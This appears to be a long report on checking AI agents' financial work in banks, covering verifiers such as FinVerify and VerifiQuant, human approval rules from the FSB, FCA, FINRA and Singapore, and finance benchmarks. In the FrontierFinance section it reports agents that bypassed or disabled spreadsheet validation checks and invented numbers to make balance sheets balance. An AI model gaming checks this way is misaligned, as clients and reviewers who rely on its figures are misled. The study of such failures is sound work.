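Only two errors were in accounting integrity, so recalculation alone would have caught very few. The exact shares are less certain, because a language model assigned each error to one category and no person validated the result. An error such as Walmart's could reasonably go under either wrong source or wrong definition.

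A claim in FinVerify consists of a reported value, the calculation that produced it and the agent's citations. A language model first reads the question, the evidence and the agent's record. For every number in the calculation, it supplies an exact quote from the evidence and notes the period, unit, entity and accounting basis. Ordinary code then discards any quote that is not in the evidence or does not contain the number. This prevents the model from inventing support but not from attaching the wrong period to a genuine quote.

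Fixed rules determine which requirements apply. Every number needs a source, but numbers must be comparable only in certain cases, such as when a calculation combines two numbers of a kind that should match. Each check can pass, fail or abstain. FinVerify accepts the claim if every applicable requirement passes and rejects it if a check proves a violation. If the evidence is insufficient for either, it abstains.

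One of its worked examples concerns the total current assets of Texas Instruments in the 2025 financial year. The answer under test was $8,946 million. FinVerify's language model found four items in the filing that add up to exactly that:

3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102 = 8,946

The answer correctly added four numbers from Texas Instruments' filing, all in the right units and for the right year, but it left out inventory, at $4,804 million. Including inventory brings the total to $13,750 million. US companies tag their accounts in a machine-readable format called XBRL and declare which items make up each total. Texas Instruments had declared five items for this one. FinVerify checked the answer against the company's formula rather than the answer's own, so it rejected the answer.

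### How many errors FinVerify stops, and at what cost

Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on five sets of answers and compared it with an AI judge that reads each answer and accepts or rejects it. In the counts below, abstentions are escalations, so FinVerify raises a false alarm when it abstains on a correct answer.

| Test set | False passes: FinVerify | False passes: AI judge | False alarms: FinVerify | False alarms: AI judge |
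|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 21 of 190 | 120 of 190 | 98 of 167 | 12 of 167 |
| XBRLFiling | 1 of 99 | 4 of 99 | 17 of 501 | 247 of 501 |
| FinanceBench-67 | 4 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 16 of 45 | 22 of 45 |
| FinQA | 49 of 117 | 26 of 117 | 86 of 483 | 333 of 483 |
| TAT-QA | 43 of 59 | 15 of 59 | 40 of 541 | 338 of 541 |

The multi-step answers in Agent Finance Reasoning, the Snorkel dataset, are the closest to an agent's real work. FinVerify rejected 135 of the 190 wrong answers (71%) and abstained on another 34. It accepted the remaining 21 (11%), while the judge accepted 63% of the wrong answers. But FinVerify also stopped or escalated 59% of the correct answers, compared with 7% for the judge, and nearly one in four of the 90 answers it accepted were wrong. The result on new agents could be worse, since Guan and colleagues derived their categories from the same wrong answers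 they used in the test.

FinVerify did best on XBRLFiling, where it could recompute nearly every total from tagged data and the company's declared sums. On FinQA and TAT-QA, it had only a passage of text and a table, and it let through 42% and 73% of the wrong answers respectively. A client's source-of-wealth file is more like these last two sets, because sale agreements and payslips don't come with standard tags or a declaration of which numbers add up to which. Banks should not expect FinVerify to do as well on their own documents as it did on XBRLFiling.

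The comparison is also unfair to the judge, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, because FinVerify could read filings that the judge could not. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model much less capable than the best available. A stronger judge with the same documents might narrow the gap. Stronger agents still need to be checked. NumTrace audited agents including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and Guan and colleagues report that most failing claims had the right value but referred to the wrong thing.

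An earlier verifier, *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), is stricter about formulas. It takes the formula from the question, the company's filing or a registry of standard definitions, never from the answer under test, and abstains if it finds none. In 18 combinations of answer model and test set, VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong. The smallest of these results rest on just ten accepted answers, so the true error rate among accepted answers could be as high as about 31%.

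Guan and colleagues reused the 600 XBRLFiling answers from Hall and colleagues' study, but did not run VeriFin and FinVerify against each other. VeriFin accepted no wrong answers but rejected 46 correct ones, while FinVerify accepted one wrong answer and rejected 17 correct ones. These rejections show that a verifier's "proof" of an error can be mistaken. In one case, VeriFin compared a correct figure for the 2025 financial year with data for 2026.

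Much of this evidence comes from one group. Xiao-Yang Liu of Columbia University is an author of the certification proposal, FinVerify, NumTrace and the memo study, and has received a research award from JPMorgan Chase, which helped write SAFR. The group acknowledges that it did not measure how much each of FinVerify's five sets of checks contributes, and it describes the system as an aid to human reviewers that does not approve outputs.

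### When VerifiQuant refuses or asks

Some questions have no justified answer because an input is missing or the wording allows two different calculations. If a client's file omits the interest rate on a loan, a model can assume one and produce a repayment figure that looks as sound as any other. Recalculating with the same assumed rate would only confirm the figure. *VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a number is justified before calculating it.

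VerifiQuant has a library of Financial Inference Contracts, one for each family of formulas. A contract states when the formula applies, which inputs are required, how to calculate the result, and which limits and ambiguities to check. For example, the loan contract requires the principal, the annual interest rate and the term in years. The rate should be entered as a decimal, so 6% is 0.06. If someone enters 6, a boundary check stops the calculation. An entry of 0.6 is within the limit but could mean 60% or 0.6%, so the contract requires the system to ask which was meant.

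The system goes through these checks before calculating:

| Check | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does any contract cover the request? | Refuse |
| Intent | Is it clear which quantity the user wants? | Ask which one |
| Inputs | Are all the required inputs present? | Ask for the missing ones |
| Boundaries | Are the values within the declared limits? | Stop and name the limit |
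| Ambiguity | Is it clear how to read the inputs? | Ask, or calculate with a warning |

A language model selects the contract, matches values in the text to the contract's inputs and judges whether any ambiguity remains. Ordinary code checks for missing inputs and broken limits, and it performs the calculation. The calculation is therefore deterministic, but its inputs depend on the model.

To test VerifiQuant, Ko and colleagues turned ordinary finance questions into 80 traps designed to have no legitimate unqualified answer. They removed a required input, inserted an implausible value, deleted a convention or asked for something out of scope. A comparison system received VerifiQuant's contracts as reference material, then wrote and ran its own program. It gave a number on 48.8% of the traps, or 27.5% when its instructions also listed the types of check to perform, compared with 10.4% for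 VerifiQuant.

In one trap, Ko and colleagues changed a stock's opening price from $150 to $2.50 and left its closing price at $165. Both versions of the comparison system reported a weekly gain of 6,500%. VerifiQuant stopped because its contract flags price changes above 200%.

Most of the advantage came from ambiguous questions, where VerifiQuant gave a number 21.7% of the time, compared with 80% for the comparison system with the list of checks. When inputs were missing, that comparison system made no mistakes, while VerifiQuant gave a number in 10% of cases. Both failures came from faulty traps that removed an input with a valid default value. A bank whose main problem is incomplete files could probably get much of the benefit from better instructions.

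To test which part of the design matters, Ko and colleagues also had a language model read each contract's checks in separate stages, without running the contract's code. It did about as well on the traps, giving a number on 8.8% of them, but it answered fewer legitimate questions, mainly because some of its own programs failed to run. The safety gain therefore seems to come from making decisions one at a time against a written specification. The fixed code mostly helps the system answer legitimate questions.

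Refusal also reduces the number of correct answers on ordinary questions. On 250 well-posed questions, VerifiQuant answered 81.2% correctly and 2.8% wrongly and declined the rest, while the plain comparison system answered 96.8% correctly and 2.4% wrongly. VerifiQuant reached 93.6% when it could ask for clarification and try again, but it asked a simulated user who could see the solution method, and real clients and managers would be less helpful.

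The contract library matters even more. Ko and colleagues removed some of its contracts and asked 199 questions that none of the remaining ones covered. VerifiQuant declined 88.9% of them and answered 7% correctly, while the comparison system answered 95% correctly. The refusals barely reduced the share of wrong numbers, which was 4.0% for VerifiQuant and 4.5% for the comparison system. A bank that adopted this design would need contracts for the sales, inheritances, dividends and other events in its clients' files before the tool was very useful.

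Ko and colleagues also tried 80 questions labelled by five finance-trained people who had not seen the contracts or the systems' answers. The labellers judged that 46 of the questions should not get a plain number. VerifiQuant gave one for 4 of these and the comparison system with the list of checks for 6, a difference that could easily be chance. VerifiQuant also answered only 7 of the other 34 questions, which should have received a number. The trap results are therefore good evidence that the checks work within the library, but not that they would improve a bank's handling of everyday questions.

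VerifiQuant does not verify where an input came from, which is its most relevant limit for the invented case. A wrong value passes if it is plausible. If the language model wrongly enters S$12 million as the price of the client's own stake, the rest of the calculation will use that figure.

### Checking the S$12 million by hand

The source-of-wealth report states that the client received S$12 million from the sale of the company. A verifier, whether a person or a program, could test this as follows:

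1. Locate the sale price. The sale agreement gives S$12 million, and it describes this as the price of the whole company.
2. Locate the shareholding. The share register gives the client 40%. The verifier should confirm that the entry was still current on the day of the sale.
3. Calculate the client's proceeds before tax and fees: 0.40 × S$12 million = S$4.8 million.
4. Compare the result with the report. The difference is S$7.2 million, which is far too large to be rounding.
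5. Flag the mismatch and attach the passages from the agreement and the register, so that the relationship manager can see both inputs.

A verifier can easily do the first step badly by searching the agreement for "12 million", finding it and stopping there. It also has to establish what is being bought for S$12 million, which means checking the share register.

FinVerify's published rules might not catch this error. The agent copied a single figure and calculated nothing, so the rule requiring a source would apply, and the agreement would satisfy it. With no second number to compare and no calculation to repeat, FinVerify would probably accept the claim unless someone had added a definition of a part-owner's sale proceeds to its registry. Under its rule, VeriFin would abstain because it would have no independent formula. A contract in the style of VerifiQuant could require the client's percentage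 as an input and list as an ambiguity whether the price is for the company or the stake, but someone would first have to write that contract.

The formula in step 3 is the same as the multiplication rule added to the gate. The two approaches differ when nobody has written a formula for a claim. A strict verifier is then safer against new kinds of error, because it withholds the report until evidence supports the claim, while a gate releases the report unless it breaks a rule.

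A strict rule that withheld a memo over a single unsettled claim would let few memos through. In the memo study, Luo and colleagues' software fully verified only 37% to 47% of each agent's claims, even though the agents had written the memos from the same filings the software checked them against. It partly verified many others, and some were analytical judgements that no document could confirm. But 5% to 11% were factual claims that it could not settle, or three to five per memo. A bank could instead reserve the strict rule for the claims that matter most, such as the amount and origin of each large source of wealth.

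The verifier should instead abstain on the second agent's insight that the client has S$12 million to invest, because neither sale document can confirm or refute it. It should abstain until somebody obtains a current account statement or asks the client, and it must exclude the first agent's report from its evidence. Whether an investment of that size would suit the client is a separate question, which the sale documents can't answer either.

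## The case for approval by an accountable person

Documents can show how much the client received from the company sale, but not whether the bank should accept the client or whether the client should invest any of the money. People who favour human approval argue that these decisions take judgement that nobody can fully write down as rules, and that someone must answer for the result. They want a named person to approve outputs on these questions before they take effect.

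Suppose the first agent had got the sum right and reported S$4.8 million. The gate and the verifier would both pass the report. But the relationship manager notices that the buyer is the client's brother-in-law, and that he paid twice the company's valuation from a year earlier. The company may have won a large contract since then, or the family may be using the sale to launder money. A bank can write a rule that escalates sales to relatives, but the rule would miss a sale to an old friend, and a person would still have to judge whether the client's explanation is believable.

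Insights raise the same difficulty. An adviser may know that a client is about to divorce and wants to keep cash available, although nobody has entered this in the client record. An agent that reads only the record could draft a suggestion that is accurate and permitted but wrong for this client.

A manager who is responsible for a report can lose their job or the right to work in the industry if it is wrong, so they have a reason to ask difficult questions before signing. An agent loses nothing when a report is wrong, even if the bank retrains it or switches it off. After the 2023 money-laundering case, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) sanctioned individuals as well as institutions.

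But responsibility alone does not require a person to approve each output. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that UK rules make named managers accountable for parts of a business but have never required them to perform every activity personally. In May 2026, Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important to retain overall accountability. A manager can be accountable for a well-tested gate, just as for a well-trained team. The need for judgement is the better reason to require a person's approval, but it applies only where judgement could change the decision.

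### What the FSB changed between June and October

The Financial Stability Board published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June. One of the draft's 12 practices covers human oversight, which the board considers meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene".

Incentive may be the hardest to secure in source-of-wealth work. The relationship manager usually knows the client best but may be under pressure to open the account. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. It also advises firms to have deployed systems monitored by staff who did not help build them. By the same reasoning, a bank could require someone with no sales target to give final approval of a large source of wealth.

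The FSB published its final practices on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB strengthened its advice on agents after receiving comments on the draft, and because more firms wanted to use agents.

| | June draft | October final |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the amount of oversight | Materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability | The same factors |
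| When an agent needs approval | At "appropriate checkpoints", such as high-risk actions or steps outside its scope | When it meets clear, risk-based triggers that the firm has set |
| Higher-risk uses | A choice of forms of oversight to fit the risk | More intensive human oversight "will be critical" |
| Agents compared with staff | Adapt human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals unexpectedly |

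The five factors appear in the draft and, according to the Greek outlet Infocom, in the final text. The approval triggers build on the draft, which already told firms to define actions that require approval. Firms must now also decide in advance what sets off a request. For example, software can apply the trigger "check any report in which one sale explains more than a quarter of the client's wealth", whereas "check high-risk reports" leaves the decision to whoever is on duty.

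The removal of "synthetic employees" matters for approval because an agent's record is weaker evidence of reliability than an employee's. A supervisor typically reads all of a new employee's reports, then fewer as the employee proves reliable. This makes sense because someone who has handled 50 company sales correctly probably understands what a shareholding is. But an agent may handle 50 sales by sole owners correctly and still fail on the first sale by a part-owner. It can also change after it has earned the supervisor's trust. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially if they "gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". A bank should therefore tighten approval again after any such change, even if the agent's record is excellent.

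Some controls that firms use for staff still make sense for agents. The draft recommended giving each agent its own identifier and minimal permissions, and keeping a record of its work. Firms can use these controls without thinking of the agent as an employee.

The practices are not binding. The FSB describes them as a menu and does not intend them as an international standard, though the draft strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to refer to them.

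### Proportionality and proof that an approval worked

The financial industry mostly wanted room to decide how much oversight each use needs. In July, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB for a principles-based approach proportionate to risk. The FSB's draft already included proportionality, so there was little dispute about it. The open question is who decides that a use is low-risk. A bank that classifies its own agents has a financial reason to put one that is expensive to oversee in a lower-risk category.

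In another reply, Andrew Devin, who responded as an individual, proposed that firms hold evidence for each decision in which they materially relied on AI. The proposal would cover decisions on credit, compliance and customer outcomes, but not administrative help. Devin did not want the FSB to prescribe any particular technology. Neither CNA nor PYMNTS mentions an evidence requirement among the October changes.

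The proposal addresses a weakness in approval. A log entry showing that a manager approved the S$12 million report at 10:42 proves only that the manager clicked a button. Better evidence would include the version the manager saw, the passages they opened, any corrections, and the reason for the decision. This still couldn't prove that the manager thought about the shareholding, but an investigator could see whether the manager had opened the share register.

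The FSB's draft also advises firms to investigate people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. Longer runs of unchanged approvals are stronger evidence of poor review. Suppose 2% of an agent's drafts are wrong and the errors are independent. The probability that 50 drafts in a row are all correct is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so a reviewer who approves 50 unchanged may be doing the job properly. For 300 drafts the probability is about 0.2%, so if a reviewer approves that many unchanged, the bank should find out what the reviewer has been missing.

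### Personal responsibility in the UK

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has no special rulebook for AI. It relies on existing frameworks, including the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to consumers, and the Senior Managers regime requires named individuals to take reasonable steps to control their areas of the business.

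In January 2026 a House of Commons committee criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach and asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. Greenberg Traurig's *AI In UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions. The FCA praised firms that kept human oversight meaningful instead of treating it as a box-ticking exercise.

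On 24 November the FCA followed with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of AI in their areas, provide effective oversight and make sure escalation arrangements fit the risks. Firms that break existing requirements could face fines or public censure, and the FCA can ban individuals from regulated work.

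Buying an agent from a vendor does not transfer this responsibility. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms must show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks those systems create, and which controls would manage them in real time and under stress.

Neither account mentions a requirement for a person to approve every output. The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. But a UK bank that filed the S$12 million report would still have to explain its controls. A senior manager who had required a comparison with the share register could cite that as a reasonable step, even if a reviewer had overlooked the mismatch. A manager who had never asked how anyone checked the agent's figures would find it much harder to show that they had taken reasonable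 steps.

Many UK firms already keep people in charge of the decisions their agents support. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of 105 firms had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The figure may not hold for the whole sector because it covers only firms that completed the full survey.

### Checkpoints in Singapore and prior approval in the US

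Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, is voluntary and covers all industries. It advises organisations to set checkpoints where an agent must get human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends making approval requests easy to understand by giving the relevant context instead of long logs or raw data.

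This advice fits badly with an approval system that forwards the agent's full record. SAFR's governance envelope may list every document the agent opened and every tool it used. An auditor would want that list, but a manager deciding whether to file the report needs only two of those documents and one calculation.

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, requires a qualified supervisor to approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. Rule 2210 defines a retail communication as a written message that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which the firm must supervise under Rule 3110 but need not always approve in advance.

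A newsletter that goes to 1,000 clients normally needs approval, but a personalised insight that an agent writes for one client may not, even though it is more likely to contain an error that nobody else will notice. However, a firm can't assume that 600 near-identical messages count as correspondence just because the names differ.

FINRA's guidance on AI is separate from these binding rules. In a 2024 notice, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Its 2026 oversight report identifies agents that act without human validation as a risk and suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, leaving the choice of checkpoint to them.

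### Four ways to arrange approval

The FSB's draft recommends that a person approve every output where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives the approval of a health insurance claim as an example. Source-of-wealth reports fit this description well because the bank writes a limited number, keeps them for years and has days or weeks to decide. Bank of Singapore already sends each report through the relationship manager and internal reviewers.

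For transactions with customers' money, the draft suggests requiring approval by one or two people above a certain value. For a written assessment, the threshold needs to depend on more than value, because a small figure can have large consequences. If an agent lists a client's S$50,000 stake in a company under sanctions, the bank should care about the sanctions, however small the stake.

**Approval by sample.** The FSB suggests that people periodically spot-check what generative AI produces. Suppose that 12 of 600 insights are wrong and a reviewer reads a random 30. Even a reviewer who recognises every error has only about a 46% chance of finding at least one. If the bank releases the other 570 insights meanwhile, about 11 of the 12 errors will on average take effect unread. Holding the whole batch until the reviewer finishes is safer, but more than half the time the reviewer would find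 nothing and release all 12 errors. Sampling helps estimate an agent's error rate but gives any one client little protection.

Reviewing the output after release is reasonable if the bank can undo it before anybody relies on it, but this is no longer a pre-execution check. For example, an agent might reorganise the headings in an adviser's private notes overnight, and the adviser could restore the old version in the morning. A bank that chooses this approach needs to know how soon people use the output. If advisers read their briefings at 8 a.m., a review at noon is too late, even though the file can still be edited.

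A bank can combine these arrangements and change them as evidence comes in. The FSB's draft recommends setting triggers for moving between forms of oversight. For instance, if the bank found two serious errors in a month through sampling, it could return to approving every output of that type until it found the cause.

### Triggers for reports and insights

The bank can choose an arrangement for each output based on the output's materiality, its reversibility and the uncertainty of the evidence. Materiality is how much the output could affect a decision or a client. Reversibility is how easily the consequences of the output, rather than its text, can be undone. The table below is an illustration and does not come from any regulator.

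| Output | Materiality | Reversibility | Uncertainty | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report in which one sale or inheritance explains over a quarter of the client's wealth | High | Low | Any | Manager and independent reviewer, before filing |
| Report based on salary, with matching payslips and tax notices | Medium | Low | Low | Manager, before filing |
| Report with a missing or contradictory document on a main source of wealth | High | Low | High | Nobody approves until the manager obtains evidence |
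| Published market commentary in an adviser's briefing | Low | High | Low | Review by sample |
| Draft telling an adviser how much a client can invest | High | Medium | High without a current balance | Adviser checks the balance before using it |
| Message suggesting that a client buy or sell something | High | Low | Any | Qualified adviser, before sending |

Whether a suggestion also needs a legal suitability check is a separate matter from who approves it.

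Using a share of the client's wealth as the trigger has an advantage over using a fixed amount. Suppose the client in the invented case has another S$3 million from salary and savings. The sale is 80% of total wealth in the wrong report (12 ÷ 15) and would be about 62% in a correct one (4.8 ÷ 7.8). Both are far above a quarter, so a person sees the report either way. The trigger marks this part of the report as deserving attention but does not indicate whether it contains an error.

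The trigger could still miss an understated figure. If the agent dropped a zero and wrote S$480,000, the sale would appear to be only 14% of the client's wealth (0.48 ÷ 3.48), and the report would not get the closer review. The bank should therefore apply the trigger to the largest sums in the source documents as well as to the agent's figures.

It is difficult to measure an agent's uncertainty from its own reports. The FSB's draft lists a low confidence score as one possible reason for a person to step in, but an agent that has found "S$12 million" printed in a signed agreement could easily report high confidence. A missing share register, a conflict between two documents or a verifier's abstention would be a better trigger, because none of these depends on the agent detecting its own mistake.

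### An approval screen for the S$12 million report

The approval screen below puts the decision and the relevant evidence together. A poor screen would show the finished report, a row of green ticks for the checks it had passed, and a large "Approve" button. The manager would read a fluent account of a real sale and have no particular reason to open the share register.

| Part of the screen | What it shows |
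|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to file this report, which the bank will use in deciding whether to accept the client |
| Agent's claim | The client received S$12 million from the sale |
| Sale agreement | The clause giving S$12 million as the price of the whole company |
| Share register | The entry giving the client 40% |
| Calculation | 0.40 × S$12 million = S$4.8 million, which is S$7.2 million less than the claim |
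| Still unknown | Whether the 40% was current on the sale date, whether any shares had priority, and the tax and fees |
| Other outputs affected | A draft insight stating that the client has S$12 million to invest, now on hold |
| Choices | Correct, request evidence, reject, or approve with a written reason |

The manager should be able to open each document at the relevant passage without searching a 90-page agreement. The list of unknowns is important because S$4.8 million may also be wrong. If some of the partners' shares had priority in the sale, the manager needs the terms of those shares before correcting the report.

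This version of the screen works only if a rule or verifier has already found the mismatch. If neither has, the screen can still prompt the manager to read the two passages and enter the client's proceeds before it shows the agent's figure, and software would then compare the two figures. This takes longer than clicking a button, so a bank should probably reserve it for the largest sources of wealth.

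After a correction, the system should run its checks again and ask for approval of the new version. It should also withdraw the second agent's draft. The adviser who handles that insight needs a smaller screen showing the proposed statement, the current account balance and its date.

If a reviewer overrides the calculation, the log should record a reason specific enough for a colleague to check, such as "Client held 40% directly and 60% through a family company, see page 14" rather than "Reviewed, OK".

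### The objection that approval is too slow

Reading a morning's 600 insights at five minutes each would take 50 hours. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* argues that the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's June draft. The draft includes arrangements for software to monitor the agents and alert people, but it still holds firms and individuals ultimately accountable.

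Supporters of approval can answer that most outputs do not need it. Suppose 60 of the 600 insights state what a client can invest or suggest a transaction, while the other 540 relay published research. Approving the 60 takes five hours. Reviewing a 5% sample of the rest adds 27 insights and two and a quarter hours. Two reviewers could finish all seven and a quarter hours of work in a morning.

The time saved depends on how many insights trigger approval. If 300 needed it, the same arrangement would take more than 26 hours, and the bank would need more reviewers, fewer insights or an agent with a narrower task. Software would also have to sort the insights, and any that it wrongly treated as published research would probably go out without anyone reading them. The bank should use part of its sample to look for misclassified insights as well as wrong figures.

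Source-of-wealth reports are much less urgent. If an account takes 15 business days to open, one hour of careful approval is less than 1% of the working time available. Even a second reviewer would add little delay, unless the report waited a week in that reviewer's queue.

Approval works worst for live conversations, such as those customers have with the avatars in OCBC WoW. A bank could let the avatar explain approved research immediately and send anything that depends on the customer's own finances to an adviser, who would reply later. If the avatar gives personal suggestions immediately, a manager can still be accountable for the system as a whole, but no person will have judged the suggestion before the customer hears it.

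## Can an automated check detect a wrong assessment?

If software reliably detected incorrect reports, a bank could release most of the others without anyone reading them. People who favour automatic release expect software to manage this, at least for routine reports, while those who favour human approval expect it to miss the errors that matter most. Who is right depends on how often agents make mistakes, how many of those mistakes a check finds, and how many correct reports it stops.

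### How often agents err on financial work

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, April 2026) compares AI agents with finance professionals on long tasks. In each of the benchmark's 25 tasks, the agent has to find a company's filings and build a financial model from scratch. A financial model here is a spreadsheet that projects a company's accounts or values a deal, such as a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts.

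Graders used scoring rubrics with up to 140 criteria. A spreadsheet failed if it used the wrong filing or financial year, or if it contained typed-in numbers and no formulas. Otherwise, it lost more marks for mistakes that would take a person longer to fix. People graded ten of the tasks.

| | Finance professionals | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
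| Spreadsheets quicker to rebuild than to repair | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |

GPT-5.4 outscored the professional on three of the ten tasks. The sample is small, and some of the gap could come from differences in grading, since a finance expert graded the professionals' work and trained annotators graded the agents'.

Both agents were good at finding and summarising the relevant facts in documents but much worse at connecting them. They combined unrelated quantities in one formula, linked projections to the wrong period and typed in fixed values where a formula belonged. The S$12 million error is of this kind.

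The agents' own checks were little help. Krumdick and colleagues found that in some spreadsheets the agent had bypassed the validation checks or built them so that they had no effect. In several cases, an agent invented an implausible number to make a balance sheet balance. A gate that tested only whether the two sides were equal would have passed these balance sheets.

Newer models also fall well short of full marks on comparable work. *IPO Finance Agent* (2026) collects scores that developers reported for their own models on the Finance Agent benchmark. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) covers finance work inside companies and ran the general-purpose models at low reasoning effort. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) present a separate benchmark, also called *FrontierFinance*, with 220 investment research questions. They work for Samaya, an AI company whose own system scored highest.

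| Source and date | Benchmark | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| *IPO Finance Agent*, June 2026 | Finance Agent | GPT-5.5: 60.0% |
| *IPO Finance Agent*, June 2026 | Finance Agent v2 | Claude Opus 4.8: 53.9% |
| *FORCE-Bench*, July 2026 | Enterprise finance, accuracy | Purpose-built agent: 77%; GPT-5.5: 67%; Claude Opus 4.7: 56% |
| Zhang and colleagues, August 2026 | Investment research | Samaya's system: 56.0%; Claude Fable 5: 49.2%; Kimi K3: 46.4% |

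These scores don't form a trend, because the tasks and the marking differ. They also leave out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the best agents may now do better.

An answer can lose marks for leaving out an explanation, so a score of 60% does not mean that 40% of the outputs are wrong. The memo study by Luo and colleagues comes closer to measuring an error rate, but it also counted minor errors. None of these figures measures how often a bank's agent makes an error serious enough to change a decision.

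### Finding errors that researchers planted

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether language models can find errors in financial accounts, which is a different task from avoiding them. It used the accounts of 43 large US companies and altered copies of them, each with one wrong number, usually off by between 0.5% and 20%. Fourteen models received 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 altered ones, along with a checklist of accounting relationships to test.

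Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the clean accounts as wrong. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all 43 clean accounts, and they caught all 62 planted errors only because they flagged everything. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than either, caught all 62 errors with no false alarms.

Part of Claude Sonnet 4's success came from a flaw in the test. Some planted numbers had decimals in accounts that otherwise used whole millions, which made them easy to spot. When Panda rounded the planted numbers, the model caught 79% of them. It still raised no false alarms, but the test had only 43 clean accounts, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%.

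Panda also tested ordinary software with 15 fixed rules. On a larger set of 1,942 planted errors, the software caught 52.8% and raised no false alarms. It caught exactly the errors that broke a rule, regardless of their size. Extending the rules to 30 relationships let it catch every error, but it then also flagged every error-free set of accounts.

### When a document is missing or false

Suppose someone removes the share register from the S$12 million file. The remaining sale agreement is genuine and contains the figure in the report. A checker that tests only whether the documents support a claim will probably pass this one, because nothing left in the file contradicts it.

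The bank can reduce this risk by listing the documents that each kind of claim needs. For the sale of a company, the list might include the sale agreement, the share register on the date of sale and proof of payment. If one is missing, the check abstains and somebody asks the client for it. VerifiQuant already treats missing inputs to its formulas this way.

Treating every discrepancy as an error doesn't work either, and this explains many of the false alarms in *FinVerBench*. The accounts shown to the models omitted some lines. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and objected that the company reported current assets of $35.0 billion. The arithmetic was right, but the other $16.8 billion was in the omitted lines. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 came from real but harmless discrepancies like this one. The checklist in the models' instructions may have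 encouraged these alarms by listing simplified sums, so the models might do better with other instructions.

A false document is harder to deal with than a missing one. If the client alters the share register to show 100%, both the gate's multiplication rule and the verifier pass the report. Comparing a report with the client's documents can't show that the documents are true.

*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on company statements from cases in which the US securities regulator had taken action, including 294 misleading passages. Many of these contained no outright falsehood but misled by stressing one cause of good results and leaving out another. Given only the passage, GPT-5.5 labelled 4.1% of them (about 12) misleading, and the best model, a version of Qwen, labelled 24.5%.

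In a separate task with 34 cases, the models also received the original and corrected figures, and GPT-5.5 correctly labelled every company explanation misleading. This result does not show that the figures made the difference, because every explanation in the task was misleading and a model that always gave that answer would also have scored 100%. Neither task included honest statements, so Liu and colleagues could not measure false alarms.

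A bank therefore needs evidence that did not come from the client. If a public company registry lists shareholders, software could fetch the entry for the sale date and compare it with the client's copy. A private trust abroad may have no such record, and a person would then have to decide how much of the client's evidence to believe.

### When the agent and the checker make the same mistake

If the same language model writes and checks the report, it may misread the sale agreement the same way twice. Using another company's model as the checker helps less than one might expect.

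*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

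Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with much newer models. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models always err together. One can convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

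effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For the three models, this gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten judges built from five smaller models had a lower correlation of 0.21, but was equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. These results come from chatbot answers, so the numbers for financial reports could differ.

Variety alone doesn't make a panel accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added the five weaker models to a group of six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by themselves.

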